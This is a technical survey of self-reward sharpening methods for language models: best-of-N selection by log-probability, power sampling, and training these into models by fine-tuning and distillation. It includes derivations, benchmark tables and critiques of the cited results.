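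A program can also adjust the number of samples to each prompt. Huang, Block and colleagues give a rule for stopping once the number of samples reaches $\log(2/\delta)$ divided by the highest answer probability seen so far. In the two-token example with $\delta = 0.1$, the program stops after eight samples if it has drawn $b$, and after fifteen if it has drawn only $a$ answers. It misses the most likely answer here only if it draws fifteen $a$ answers in a row, which has a probability of about 0.05%. In general, the probability of missing the most likely answer is at most $\delta/2$, because the program draws more samples when it has found only less likely answers.

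Length is a greater difficulty. If the tokens of the most likely answer have an average probability of 0.97 (as a geometric mean), a 100-token answer appears about once in 21 samples, but a 600-token answer appears about once in 86 million. For long chains of reasoning, best-of-N therefore returns the most likely text among its samples, which is rarely the most likely text overall. Huang, Block and colleagues partly allow for this with a looser definition that accepts any answer at least $1 - \gamma$ times as probable as the best. The coverage coefficient then uses the combined probability of all acceptable answers, which can be much larger than the probability of any one of them.

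### The power distribution as the result of reinforcement learning

KL-regularised reinforcement learning leads to the power distribution when the reward is the log-probability. Before renormalising, the exponential tilt derived earlier then becomes

$$\pi(y)\, e^{\log \pi(y)/\beta} = \pi(y)^{1 + 1/\beta},$$

so $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$. A penalty of $\beta = 1/3$ thus corresponds to $\alpha = 4$, and a weaker penalty to a higher power. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, use this identity to connect methods that look unrelated. A program that samples from the power distribution at answer time and a developer who trains the model on its own log-probabilities are aiming at the same distribution.

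The power distribution needs a large exponent to separate answers that are nearly tied. If the likeliest answer is 1% more probable than the runner-up, then at $\alpha = 4$ it is only 4% more probable, and making it 19 times as probable takes an $\alpha$ of about 300. Best-of-N returns the likelier answer once it has drawn both, however small the gap. Huang, Block and colleagues therefore have to assume a minimum gap between the top answers in their analysis of reinforcement learning, but not in their analysis of best-of-N.

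### What token-level methods leave out

Sampling from the power distribution would be easy if a program could do it one token at a time. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, write out the next-token probabilities that this would require:

$$\pi_\alpha(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^\alpha \, \zeta(y_t), \qquad \zeta(y_t) = \sum_{y_{>t}} \pi(y_{>t} \mid x, y_{<t}, y_t)^\alpha.$$

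Here $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $y_{>t}$ is a possible continuation. Low-temperature sampling uses $\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^\alpha$ and leaves out the look-ahead factor $\zeta$, which depends on everything the model might write next. In the two-token example at $\alpha = 4$, $\zeta$ is 1 for $b$ and $3 \times (1/3)^4 = 1/27$ for $a$. Low-temperature sampling favours $a$ by about 5 to 1, and including $\zeta$ reverses the odds to about 5 to 1 for $b$.

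Tomihari and Sato express the gap through the Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution is spread:

$$H_\alpha(q) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_z q(z)^\alpha.$$

Let $q_a$ and $q_b$ be the distributions of what follows tokens $a$ and $b$. To get from the low-temperature odds of $a$ against $b$ to the correct odds, one multiplies by

$$\exp\big((1-\alpha)\,(H_\alpha(q_a) - H_\alpha(q_b))\big).$$

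In the example, the entropy is $\log 3$ after $a$ and zero after $b$, which again gives 1/27. Compared with low-temperature sampling, the power distribution therefore favours tokens that lead to a few likely continuations over tokens that lead to many unlikely ones. The two methods agree when the continuations are equally spread, and always agree on the last token.

Reweighting does not avoid the problem either. A sampler can draw tokens from a convenient distribution and correct the result with weights, but uneven weights make the correction unreliable. Tomihari and Sato prove that the weights stay as even as possible at each step only if the sampler draws each token from the power distribution's own next-token distribution. Computing that distribution exactly requires summing over every continuation, so the sampler has to spend computation looking ahead or revising what it has written.

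### Sampling by revision: the Metropolis–Hastings method

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, take the second course. They use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics that proposes changes to a sample and accepts or rejects each one. It compares only two answers at a time, so the unknown sum in the denominator of the power distribution cancels out. Their sampler uses $\alpha = 4$ and works as follows:

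1. Write a block of 192 tokens with the base model at temperature 1/4.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far, keep everything before it, and rewrite the rest at the same temperature.
3. Compute the acceptance probability for replacing the old text $y$ with the new text $y'$,

$$A = \min\left(1, \; \frac{\pi(y')^\alpha}{\pi(y)^\alpha} \cdot \frac{q(y \mid y')}{q(y' \mid y)}\right),$$

where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ from $y$.

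4. Switch to the new text with probability $A$, and otherwise keep the old one.
5. After ten proposals, add another block and repeat until the answer is complete.

The ratio of $q$ values corrects for bias in the proposals. In the two-token example, low-temperature proposals produce $b$ too rarely. When the current answer begins with $a$ and the proposal is $b$, the power ratio is 16 and the correction is about 1.7. Their product is 27, so the sampler always accepts. It accepts the reverse move only once in 27 times. If every proposal rewrites the answer from the first token, ten of them raise the probability of $b$ from 0.16 to 0.77, and further proposals bring it to the correct 0.84.

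Karan and Du compared the sampler with versions of the models trained on mathematics problems with known answers using GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They tested both methods on MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems), HumanEval (the 164 Python problems by Chen and colleagues) and GPQA Diamond (198 difficult multiple-choice science questions). The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each method returns a single answer.

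| Model | Test | Base model | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
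| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling beats low-temperature sampling in every row and comes within four percentage points of GRPO wherever GRPO is ahead. It does this without an answer key, which is strong evidence that the base models already gave these solutions some probability. However, the comparison makes power sampling look better than it is in two ways. Lowering the temperature alone achieves much of the gain, including 19 of the 25 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. And the largest lead over GRPO, 60 points on HumanEval, comes from a Phi model that GRPO had made worse at programming.

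The method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for the average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens. Each proposal rewrites half of the existing text on average, so the multiple grows with length. Karan and Du's formula gives a multiple of $10\,T/(4 \times 192)$ for an answer of $T$ tokens, or 40 for 3,072 tokens. The method also has to generate its proposals one at a time, whereas best-of-N can draw all of its samples at once. It still helps with fewer proposals, since using two instead of ten lowers accuracy by at most three or four percentage points.

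### Faster samplers in 2026

Ji and colleagues avoid repeated revision by estimating the look-ahead factor. At each step, they take eight candidates, generate eight trial continuations for each, raise the continuations' probabilities to the power $\alpha - 1$, and average the results. Dividing one noisy average by another introduces a bias, which they reduce with the jackknife, a standard correction that recomputes the estimate with each trial left out in turn. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the time per MATH500 problem fell from 2.5 minutes to 0.22. Accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 74.8% for Karan and Du's sampler, but a majority vote over 16 samples reached 78.9%.

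Ji and colleagues also tried their sampler on a DeepSeek mathematics model that had already been through GRPO. The sampler raised accuracy on MATH500 only from 49.2% to 50.2%, whereas it had raised the accuracy of the same family's model without GRPO from 36.2% to 46.4%. We would expect this if reinforcement learning had already done much of the sharpening.

Power-SMC, by Azizi and colleagues, generates many partial answers in parallel and gives each one a weight. At every token, it multiplies the weight by $p^\alpha/q$, where $p$ is the base model's probability for the token and $q$ is the probability with which the program sampled it. When the weights become too uneven, the program copies the partial answers with high weights and drops those with low ones. To reduce computation in other ways, *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses entropy to guide the sampling, and *Sharpen Without Search*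 (2026) trains the power distribution into the model.

Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, found an error in the implementation of the Metropolis–Hastings sampler. When a proposal ended early, the program could accept the shorter answer, but later proposals could not exceed its length. Even unlimited proposals would therefore not have produced the power distribution. Their own sampler restores the full length for every proposal. It also runs several copies at different powers, so that copies at low powers explore while copies at high powers refine. Neighbouring copies always exchange answers when the copy at the lower power holds the likelier one, and sometimes do so otherwise.

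With Qwen3-8B, a stronger model than those in the original experiments, the single-copy sampler scored 82.2% on MATH500, below the 83.9% of ordinary sampling. Four copies with exchanges scored 88.0%, compared with 86.4% for GRPO. A single copy scored 85.6% when it generated as many tokens as the four, and four copies without exchanges scored 86.0%, so extra computation alone does not account for the gain. The four copies took almost the same time per round of revision as one, but needed 3.7 times as much memory for stored intermediate results.

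### Whether the samplers reach the power distribution

A sampler might improve accuracy without producing the power distribution, since any search for likely answers might do as well. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that power samplers act as such searches in practice. Blocks of text differ in log-probability by tens of nats, so at high powers the Metropolis–Hastings sampler accepts almost any likelier block and rejects almost any less likely one. In the method by Ji and colleagues, the likeliest trial continuation dominates the average. When Talwar and colleagues tested Power-SMC, it started with 64 partial answers, but after 64 tokens the weights were so uneven that only about eight still counted.

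To test the argument, Talwar and colleagues built a simple search that isn't designed to follow the power distribution. It generates 16 answers at a low temperature, and every 64 tokens it keeps the four most likely and copies them. On MATH500 it scored 70.0% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone. With two other models it equalled Power-SMC or came within a point of it. On GPQA the search scored 1.5 to 3.2 points below Power-SMC, but ordinary best-of-N with length-normalised log-probability slightly outscored Power-SMC on all three models. These results support their reading of Power-SMC, but Talwar and colleagues did not run the same accuracy comparison for the other two samplers or examine the version with exchanges.

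They also fine-tuned models directly toward the power distribution, using the reinforcement-learning identity above. With the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, this gave the best results of any method they tried, 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. With the base version, training collapsed and the model produced answers that were far too short.

The collapse follows from the definition of the power distribution, because every additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1. Suppose a model gives one short reply a probability of 0.001 and divides the rest evenly among 100 million full solutions. An ordinary sample is almost always a full solution. At $\alpha = 4$, the short reply is about a trillion times as likely as all the full solutions combined. Best-of-N with 50 samples usually would not draw the short reply, so it could not select it. This is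 why Talwar and colleagues conclude that the approximate methods avoid the collapse by falling short of their target.

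## Training the selection into the model

A developer can amortise best-of-N or power sampling by running it once over a set of training prompts and training the model on the results. Huang, Block and colleagues analyse two ways of amortising selection by self-reward. SFT-Sharpening uses supervised fine-tuning. RLHF-Sharpening uses algorithms from reinforcement learning from human feedback, but without the human feedback.

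### Fine-tuning on the winners

SFT-Sharpening has three steps:

1. Collect $n$ prompts and draw $N$ answers to each one from the base model.
2. For each prompt $x_i$, keep the answer with the highest self-reward, $y_i^{\text{BoN}}$.
3. Fine-tune the model on the kept answers. In the theory, this means choosing, from the set $\Pi$ of models that training could produce, the one that gives those answers the highest total log-probability:

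$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{q \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q(y_i^{\text{BoN}} \mid x_i).$$

When the self-reward is log-probability, Huang, Block and colleagues can bound how often the result fails. Suppose the developer draws $N = N^* \log(2/\delta)$ answers per prompt. A failure is a prompt on which the trained model gives the base model's likeliest answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. With probability at least $1-\rho$, the share of failures is at most a constant times

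$$\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\rho)}{\delta n} + \frac{C_{\text{cov}}}{N^*}.$$

The first term is the error from training on too few prompts, and the second is the error from drawing too few answers to each. To keep both below a target $\epsilon$, $n$ has to be of order $\log|\Pi|/(\delta\epsilon)$ and $N^*$ of order $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon$. Multiplying prompts by answers per prompt gives the total number of samples:

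$$m = O\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\epsilon^2}\right).$$

The coverage coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ appears because a rarer answer takes more draws to find. The size of the model class enters as a logarithm because each training example can rule out a fraction of the remaining candidates. A smaller $\delta$ requires a more concentrated model. Halving the target $\epsilon$ quadruples the total number of answers, because it requires twice as many prompts and twice as many answers to each.

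The number of answers per prompt depends on $\epsilon$ because $C_{\text{cov}}$ is an average over prompts. The most likely answer can have a probability below $\epsilon/C_{\text{cov}}$ for at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the prompts, so about $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon$ draws are enough for the rest. Most prompts need far fewer. The stopping rule described earlier adjusts the number of draws to each prompt and so reduces the factor $1/\epsilon^2$ to $1/\epsilon$.

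Huang, Block and colleagues also prove that no method with a fixed number of draws per prompt can do much better in general. For any $C$, they construct a class of models with coverage coefficients of at most about $C$. On this class, any method that can only sample answers and read off their probabilities needs at least about

$$\frac{C \log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2\,(1 + \log(C/\epsilon))}$$

samples to give the likeliest answer more than half of the probability on all but a share $\epsilon$ of prompts. This matches the upper bound apart from logarithms and the factor $1/\delta$, which matters little in practice because any $\delta$ below one half is enough for greedy decoding. The lower bound describes the worst case, so a class with more structure may need fewer samples.

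These formulas show how the amount of data required grows, but they greatly overestimate the amount itself. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has up to $2^{112 \text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so $\log|\Pi|$ could be as high as 78 billion. The theorem would then require billions of training prompts, whereas one of the experiments described below used 500.

### Whether one model can hold the result

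The upper bound assumes that $\Pi$ contains the best-of-N distribution. This means that some setting of the model's weights must give a single sample the same distribution as the best of N samples from the base model.

Huang, Block and colleagues give a small example in which a similar requirement fails. Answers have two tokens, and the model's features for the first tokens 1 and 2 are identical, so every model in the class gives them the same probability. After 1, the second token is equally likely to be any word in a large vocabulary. After 2, one continuation has more than half the probability, so the most likely answer begins with 2. Training can never raise that answer's probability above one half, because token 1 always has as much probability as token 2. With enough samples, best-of-N sampling still returns that answer almost every time.

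Large neural networks are much more flexible than this model, so they don't necessarily fail in the same way. But finding the most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, and no amount of fine-tuning is likely to let a model do it in one pass for every prompt. Fine-tuning on the winners replaces the N parallel attempts, but the trained model still writes out its reasoning step by step.

### Reinforcement learning on the self-reward

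RLHF-Sharpening maximises the average self-reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, so its target is the power distribution with $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$. Huang, Block and colleagues analyse a version based on direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of answers. The developer draws two answers $y$ and $y'$ to each prompt from the base model and looks for the model $q$ that minimises the sum of

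$$\left(\beta \log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{q(y' \mid x)}{\pi(y' \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y' \mid x)}\right)^2.$$

The expression is zero for every pair when $q$ is the power distribution. Unlike SFT-Sharpening, this loss uses the size of the gap between two self-rewards. It needs only two answers per prompt.

The guarantee is weaker in other ways. It requires the minimum gap between the top answers mentioned earlier, called the margin: on every prompt, the likeliest answer must be at least $1+\gamma$ times as probable as any other. Up to logarithms, the number of samples is

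$$m = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{conc}} \log^3(|\Pi|/\rho)}{\gamma^2\delta^2\epsilon^2}\right),$$

where $C_{\text{conc}}$ is at least as large as $C_{\text{cov}}$ because it has to bound coverage for every model in the class. A margin of 1% makes the factor $1/\gamma^2$ equal to 10,000. The theorem also requires $\beta$ to be no larger than about $\gamma\delta\epsilon$. With a margin of 10%, $\delta = 0.4$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 0.004, which corresponds to a power of about 250. Karan and Du used a power of 4.

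### Exploring beyond the base model's samples

Both methods so far take all their training answers from the base model, so they depend on how often it produces its most likely answer. Huang, Block and colleagues show that active exploration can remove this dependence. They adapt an algorithm called XPO. In each round, it draws one answer from the model being trained and one from the base model, scores both by their probability under the base model, and refits the first model to all the pairs collected so far. An extra term in the loss lowers the probability of the base model's typical answers, which pushes the next round toward new ones.

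The bound for this method keeps the margin condition but replaces coverage with the sequential extrapolation coefficient. This coefficient roughly measures how often a model can fit all the earlier answers and still be badly wrong about the next one. It is small when the scores of a few answers determine the scores of the rest.

A linear softmax model illustrates the advantage of exploration. In this model, the probability of a whole answer is proportional to $\exp(\langle \phi(x,y), \theta\rangle)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a known list of $d$ features of the answer and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ weights. The possible answers are points on a unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, at least 1/4 apart, and their number grows exponentially with $d$. The weights equal one of these points, which makes it the most likely answer. It is at least 3% more probable than any other answer, but never more than $e^2$,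 or about 7.4, times as probable. The base model therefore spreads its probability over exponentially many answers, and SFT-Sharpening needs exponentially many samples to find the best one. Exploration needs only polynomially many in $d$, because the log-probability is linear in the features, so the log-probabilities of slightly more than $d$ well-chosen answers determine all the others.

This setting is far from practice. A language model computes probabilities token by token from features it has learned, and no linear formula describes its distribution over whole answers. Even a linear softmax model with two tokens can break the assumption that the class contains the sharpened model, as the earlier example shows. Huang, Block and colleagues also point out that anyone who knows $\theta$ can sharpen the one-step model without sampling, by multiplying $\theta$ by $1 + 1/\beta$. A developer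 sharpening their own model knows its weights. The theorem also covers only the number of samples, not the computation needed to refit the model after each round. The result proves that at least one method can succeed despite poor coverage, but it is not evidence that exploration would help a real language model.

### The SFT-Sharpening experiment

Huang, Block and colleagues tested only SFT-Sharpening in training. They chose four combinations of model and task on which best-of-N by log-probability had already worked well at inference time. For each prompt, they drew 50 answers at temperature 1 and kept the most likely one. They then fine-tuned the model on these answers with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They sampled single answers from the trained model at temperature 1, compared them with greedy decoding from the base model, and averaged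 the results over three random seeds.

| Model | Task | Relative change in accuracy | Change in log-probability of the answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | MATH (competition mathematics) | +19.2% ± 2.4 | +48.3 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +1.8% ± 0.6 | +1.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (true-or-false logic) | +12.5% ± 1.1 | +5.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | +8.9% ± 5.6 | +5.7 |

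The accuracy figures are relative, so a 19.2% rise would take a model from 40% to 47.7%. Greedy decoding is a fairly demanding baseline, because it usually gives better answers than sampling at temperature 1.

However, the table reports the best checkpoint from each training run, after a search over LoRA sizes, learning-rate schedules and weight decay. Picking the highest of many noisy measurements makes a result look better than it is. If a run had 20 checkpoints of equal quality, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best of them would score 1.9 points too high on average. Averaging over seeds doesn't correct this when every seed contributes its own best checkpoint.

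The gain on GSM8K is small enough for this effect to explain it, especially since accuracy fluctuated a lot during training. The Mistral result is also weak, because the spread between seeds is more than half the gain, and accuracy fell sharply at the start of training and took about 90% of the run to recover. The other two gains are much larger than their spread and came from steadier runs, so they are probably real but somewhat overstated.

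Even at its best, the trained Phi model did not fully match best-of-N at answer time. In a separate test on MATH with N at 10, 25 and 50, a larger N led to modestly higher log-probability and accuracy after training, as the theory predicts.

### Power self-distillation

Tomihari and Sato train a model to imitate power sampling instead of best-of-N. They start from the self-reward objective of RLHF-Sharpening, which for a model $q$ equals $-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\alpha)$ plus a constant, where $\pi_\alpha$ is the power distribution. Maximising this objective directly requires averaging over answers from $q$, so the developer has to keep generating new answers as the model changes. Tomihari and Sato instead minimise $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\alpha \,\|\, q)$, which has the same optimum, $q = \pi_\alpha$, but averages over answers from $\pi_\alpha$. The developer can generate these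 answers once and store them, and minimising the new objective is then ordinary fine-tuning on them.

For their main experiment, they used Karan and Du's sampler with $\alpha = 4$ to answer 500 MATH problems that are not in MATH500. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those answers with LoRA for three epochs, without checking any against an answer key. The table shows MATH500 results over four seeds. Low temperature is a temperature of 1/4, and the last column gives the accuracy when the program keeps the one of the four answers with the highest log-probability per token.

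| Model | Decoding | Accuracy of one answer | Log-probability per token | Accuracy of best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Standard | 0.508 ± 0.016 | −0.316 | 0.680 |
| Base | Low temperature | 0.683 ± 0.014 | −0.061 | 0.756 |
| Base | Power sampling | 0.714 ± 0.006 | −0.077 | 0.742 |
| Distilled | Standard | 0.643 ± 0.025 | −0.089 | 0.764 |
| Distilled | Low temperature | 0.722 ± 0.009 | −0.043 | 0.768 |

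With standard sampling, training raises accuracy by 13.5 percentage points, about two-thirds of what power sampling adds. But lowering the base model's temperature adds 17.5 points and takes no extra compute. It is fairer to compare the two models at low temperature, where training adds 3.9 points. The distilled model beats power sampling by only 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500, so the two are effectively equal. The base model can also beat the distilled model's single answers by drawing four answers at low temperature and keeping the most likely one.

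The main benefit is therefore saving compute, because the fine-tuned model needs only one ordinary sample per answer. On one GPU, generating the training answers took more than a day and fine-tuning took less than an hour. The training data took 500 runs of the power sampler, so a developer who would otherwise use that sampler saves compute overall after slightly more than 500 questions.

Tomihari and Sato also bound how much of the power distribution's gain in accuracy passes to the distilled model. If sampling exactly from the power distribution would raise accuracy by $\Gamma$, the distilled model gains at least

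$$\Gamma - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\alpha \,\|\, q)}.$$

For the 20.6-point gain in the table, this guarantees an improvement only when the KL divergence is below 0.085 nats for a whole answer. Answers here are hundreds of tokens long, so the guarantee requires the two models to agree almost perfectly at every token. The distilled model probably falls well short of that and improves anyway.

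The gains vary between models. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 41.0% to 63.1% with standard sampling, while Phi-3.5-mini rose only from 44.9% to 47.0%. Lowering the distilled Phi model's temperature reduced its accuracy to 45.7%, below the 51.3% from power sampling with the undistilled model. For programming, Tomihari and Sato trained on one set of Python problems (MBPP) and tested on another (HumanEval). Phi's score rose from 54.9% to 63.4% with standard sampling and to 71.5% at low temperature, about the same as the 71.2% from power sampling.

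Reinforcement learning on the self-reward had much less effect in the same study. Tomihari and Sato trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO at $\beta = 0.33$, a setting with almost the same theoretical optimum as power sampling at $\alpha = 4$. The model scored 49.9% with standard sampling and 69.9% at low temperature, close to the base model's 50.8% and 68.3%. A version of distillation that generated new answers during training scored 49.6% and took about 31 times as long per update. Two methods with the same target can thus produce very different results after limited training. Reinforcement learning might work better in other settings, since Talwar and colleagues got their best results by training an instruction-tuned model directly toward the power distribution.

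### Distilling the choices of a reward model

Developers can train best-of-N selection into a model in the same way when the score comes from a separate reward model. Researchers have mostly studied how to match the whole best-of-N distribution in this case, whereas the goal in the sharpening theory is a single best answer.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) compares two directions of the KL divergence between the model in training, $q$, and the best-of-N distribution, $\pi_N$. Minimising the forward direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N \,\|\, q)$, means fine-tuning on the winners, with the same loss as SFT-Sharpening. This loss penalises $q$ for giving a low probability to answers that best-of-N would return, so $q$ tends to spread its probability widely. Each training answer requires N samples and N reward scores.

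The backward direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_N)$, penalises $q$ for producing answers that best-of-N would rarely return. With N = 8, best-of-N makes an answer with the median score 16 times less likely than under the base model. Since best-of-N is approximately an exponential tilt, minimising this divergence is a form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $1/(N-1)$ and reward $\log F(y)$, where $F(y)$ is the share of base-model answers to the prompt that score no higher than $y$. Training requires no best-of-N samples, but it does require fresh answers from $q$ throughout and enough base-model answers to each prompt to estimate $F(y)$. It may also cause $q$ to collapse onto a narrow set of answers.

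Sessa and colleagues minimise a weighted average of the forward and backward divergences, known as the Jeffreys divergence. They tested it on news summaries with N = 8, using 16 base-model samples per prompt to estimate $F$. With equal weights, both divergences fell, and reward rose about as much as with the backward divergence alone. Reward rose less with the forward divergence alone.

With a large N, the forward direction needs more samples and the backward direction becomes sensitive to errors in $F$, because $\pi_N$ depends on $F^{N-1}$. If an answer's true position is 0.95 but is estimated as 1, its probability comes out about 1.4 times too high at N = 8 and 25 times too high at N = 64. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by repeating the process with a small N. Taking the best of two samples from a model that already matches best-of-2 is the same as taking the best of four from the original.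 Ten perfect rounds with N = 2 would therefore match best-of-1,024, although in practice each round adds some error.

The BoNBoN method of Gui and colleagues uses the worst of the N samples as well as the best. It combines fine-tuning on the winner with a squared loss on the log-odds between the two. For long answers, best-of-N shifts those log-odds by an average of

$$(N-1)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N-1}\right),$$

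or about 18 nats for N = 8, and the loss trains the model toward this shift. The developer still pays for N samples per prompt, but can draw them all before training starts and learns from two of them instead of one. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, by Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), uses only the backward divergence. It therefore avoids drawing best-of-N samples, but has the same need for fresh answers during training and for estimates of $F$.

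## When the model's confidence is a good guide to correctness

Selecting responses by self-reward guarantees only a higher self-reward. Tomihari and Sato give an exact condition for when accuracy also rises under the power distribution.

### The covariance condition

For one prompt, let $r^*(y)$ be the true reward of answer $y$, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The average true reward under the power distribution $\pi_\alpha$ is

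$$R(\alpha) = \sum_y \pi_\alpha(y)\, r^*(y).$$

Differentiating $\pi_\alpha(y)$ with respect to $\alpha$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \pi_\alpha(y)}{\partial \alpha} = \pi_\alpha(y)\left(\log \pi(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[\log \pi]\right).$$

An answer therefore gains probability when its log-probability is above the current average and loses probability when it is below. Multiplying by $r^*(y)$ and summing over all answers gives

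$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[r^* \log \pi] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[r^*]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[\log \pi] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}(r^*, \log \pi).$$

When every answer is either right or wrong, the covariance has a simpler form. If $p$ is the accuracy at the current $\alpha$, it equals

$$p(1-p)\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[\log \pi \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[\log \pi \mid \text{wrong}]\right).$$

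More sharpening raises accuracy exactly when correct answers have a higher average log-probability than wrong ones. The change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model answers correctly, so it is small when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong.

In the earlier example, answers A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their average log-probability is −1.03. The table shows how fast accuracy changes at $\alpha = 1$, where sharpening starts.

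| Correct answer | Its log-probability | Rate of change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.69 | +0.17 |
| B | −1.20 | −0.05 |
| C | −1.61 | −0.12 |

Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 1.1 would therefore add about 1.7 percentage points if A is correct and remove about 1.2 if C is.

The covariance can change sign as $\alpha$ grows. The earlier model gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.4 and the correct answer 0.3. If thirty other wrong answers have a probability of 0.01 each, the rate at $\alpha = 1$ is +0.27, because the correct answer is much more likely than most of the wrong ones.

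| Power $\alpha$ | 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 37% | 36% | 24% | 9% |

Mild sharpening takes probability from the thirty unlikely answers and gives some of it to the correct one. Stronger sharpening moves probability from the correct answer to the likelier wrong one. So a positive covariance in the base model doesn't guarantee that a power of 4 will help. The covariance is the rate of gain at each power, and the total gain is its integral from 1 to $\alpha$.

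A similar condition holds for best-of-N sampling, because it is approximately an exponential tilt with $\log F(y)$ as the reward. By the same derivation, accuracy changes with N at the rate $\mathrm{Cov}(r^*, \log F)$ under the best-of-N distribution.

### Tests of selection by log-probability

Huang, Block and colleagues tested selection by log-probability on seven models, including four from Microsoft's Phi family and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The six main tasks were GSM8K, MATH, the logic puzzles of ProntoQA, and college-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. For most tasks they used the first 256 questions. They sampled up to 50 answers per question at temperature 1, with a limit of 512 tokens, and returned the answer with the highest total log-probability.

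Best-of-N sampling beat a single sample at temperature 1 for every combination of model and task. Results against greedy decoding were mixed. Every model improved on at least one task, and each task had at least one model that improved. Both statements could be true with improvement in only seven of the 42 combinations, although the team describes improvement over greedy decoding as frequent. Repeating each test with ten random seeds averaged out luck in the sampling, but not in the choice of questions. At 50% accuracy, 256 questions give a standard error of about three percentage points, so small differences between combinations are unreliable.

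Gains usually levelled off at 10 to 20 samples, and so did the log-probability of the selected answers. Accuracy sometimes fell as N grew, and Huang, Block and colleagues give two reasons. Some models, such as Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, already performed poorly on the task, and their log-probabilities were a poor signal of correctness. In other cases, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on GSM8K, selection favoured short answers that left out the reasoning needed to solve the problem.

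The team also compared the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers directly, and the distribution for correct answers was higher for every model and task they examined. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it pools answers to different questions. Suppose every answer to an easy question has a log-probability of −20 and is right 90% of the time, while every answer to a hard question has −100 and is right 10% of the time. With equal numbers of each, correct answers average −28 and wrong ones −92. But answers to the same question all have the same log-probability, so it can't help choose between them. The accuracy results don't have this problem, because best-of-N compares answers only within a question.

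### Controls with an untrained model and artificial rewards

Tomihari and Sato tested what happens when self-reward has no connection to correctness by applying power sampling to a randomly initialised Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its average log-probability per token rose from −13.4 to −12.4, and choosing the best of four power samples raised it to −12.1. Accuracy on MATH500 stayed at zero. The control confirms that self-reward can rise without any gain in accuracy, but it is an easy case because the model produced no correct answers for even a perfect checker to select.

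In a second experiment, Tomihari and Sato used artificial rewards. They hashed each answer's text to get an effectively random number unrelated to the answer's quality. They then mixed this number and some noise with the self-reward in varying proportions, so that the covariance between the mixture and the self-reward ranged from negative to positive. Power sampling changed each mixture's average roughly in proportion to this covariance.

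The result illustrates the condition more than it tests it. Power sampling has no systematic effect on the hash, so any change in the mixture comes from the self-reward's share. That share also determines the covariance, so any method that raises the self-reward would produce a similar straight line.

When Tomihari and Sato increased the power on MATH500, self-reward and accuracy rose together. But in the earlier results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, low-temperature sampling had a higher self-reward than power sampling and a lower accuracy.

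### Length and the choice of self-reward

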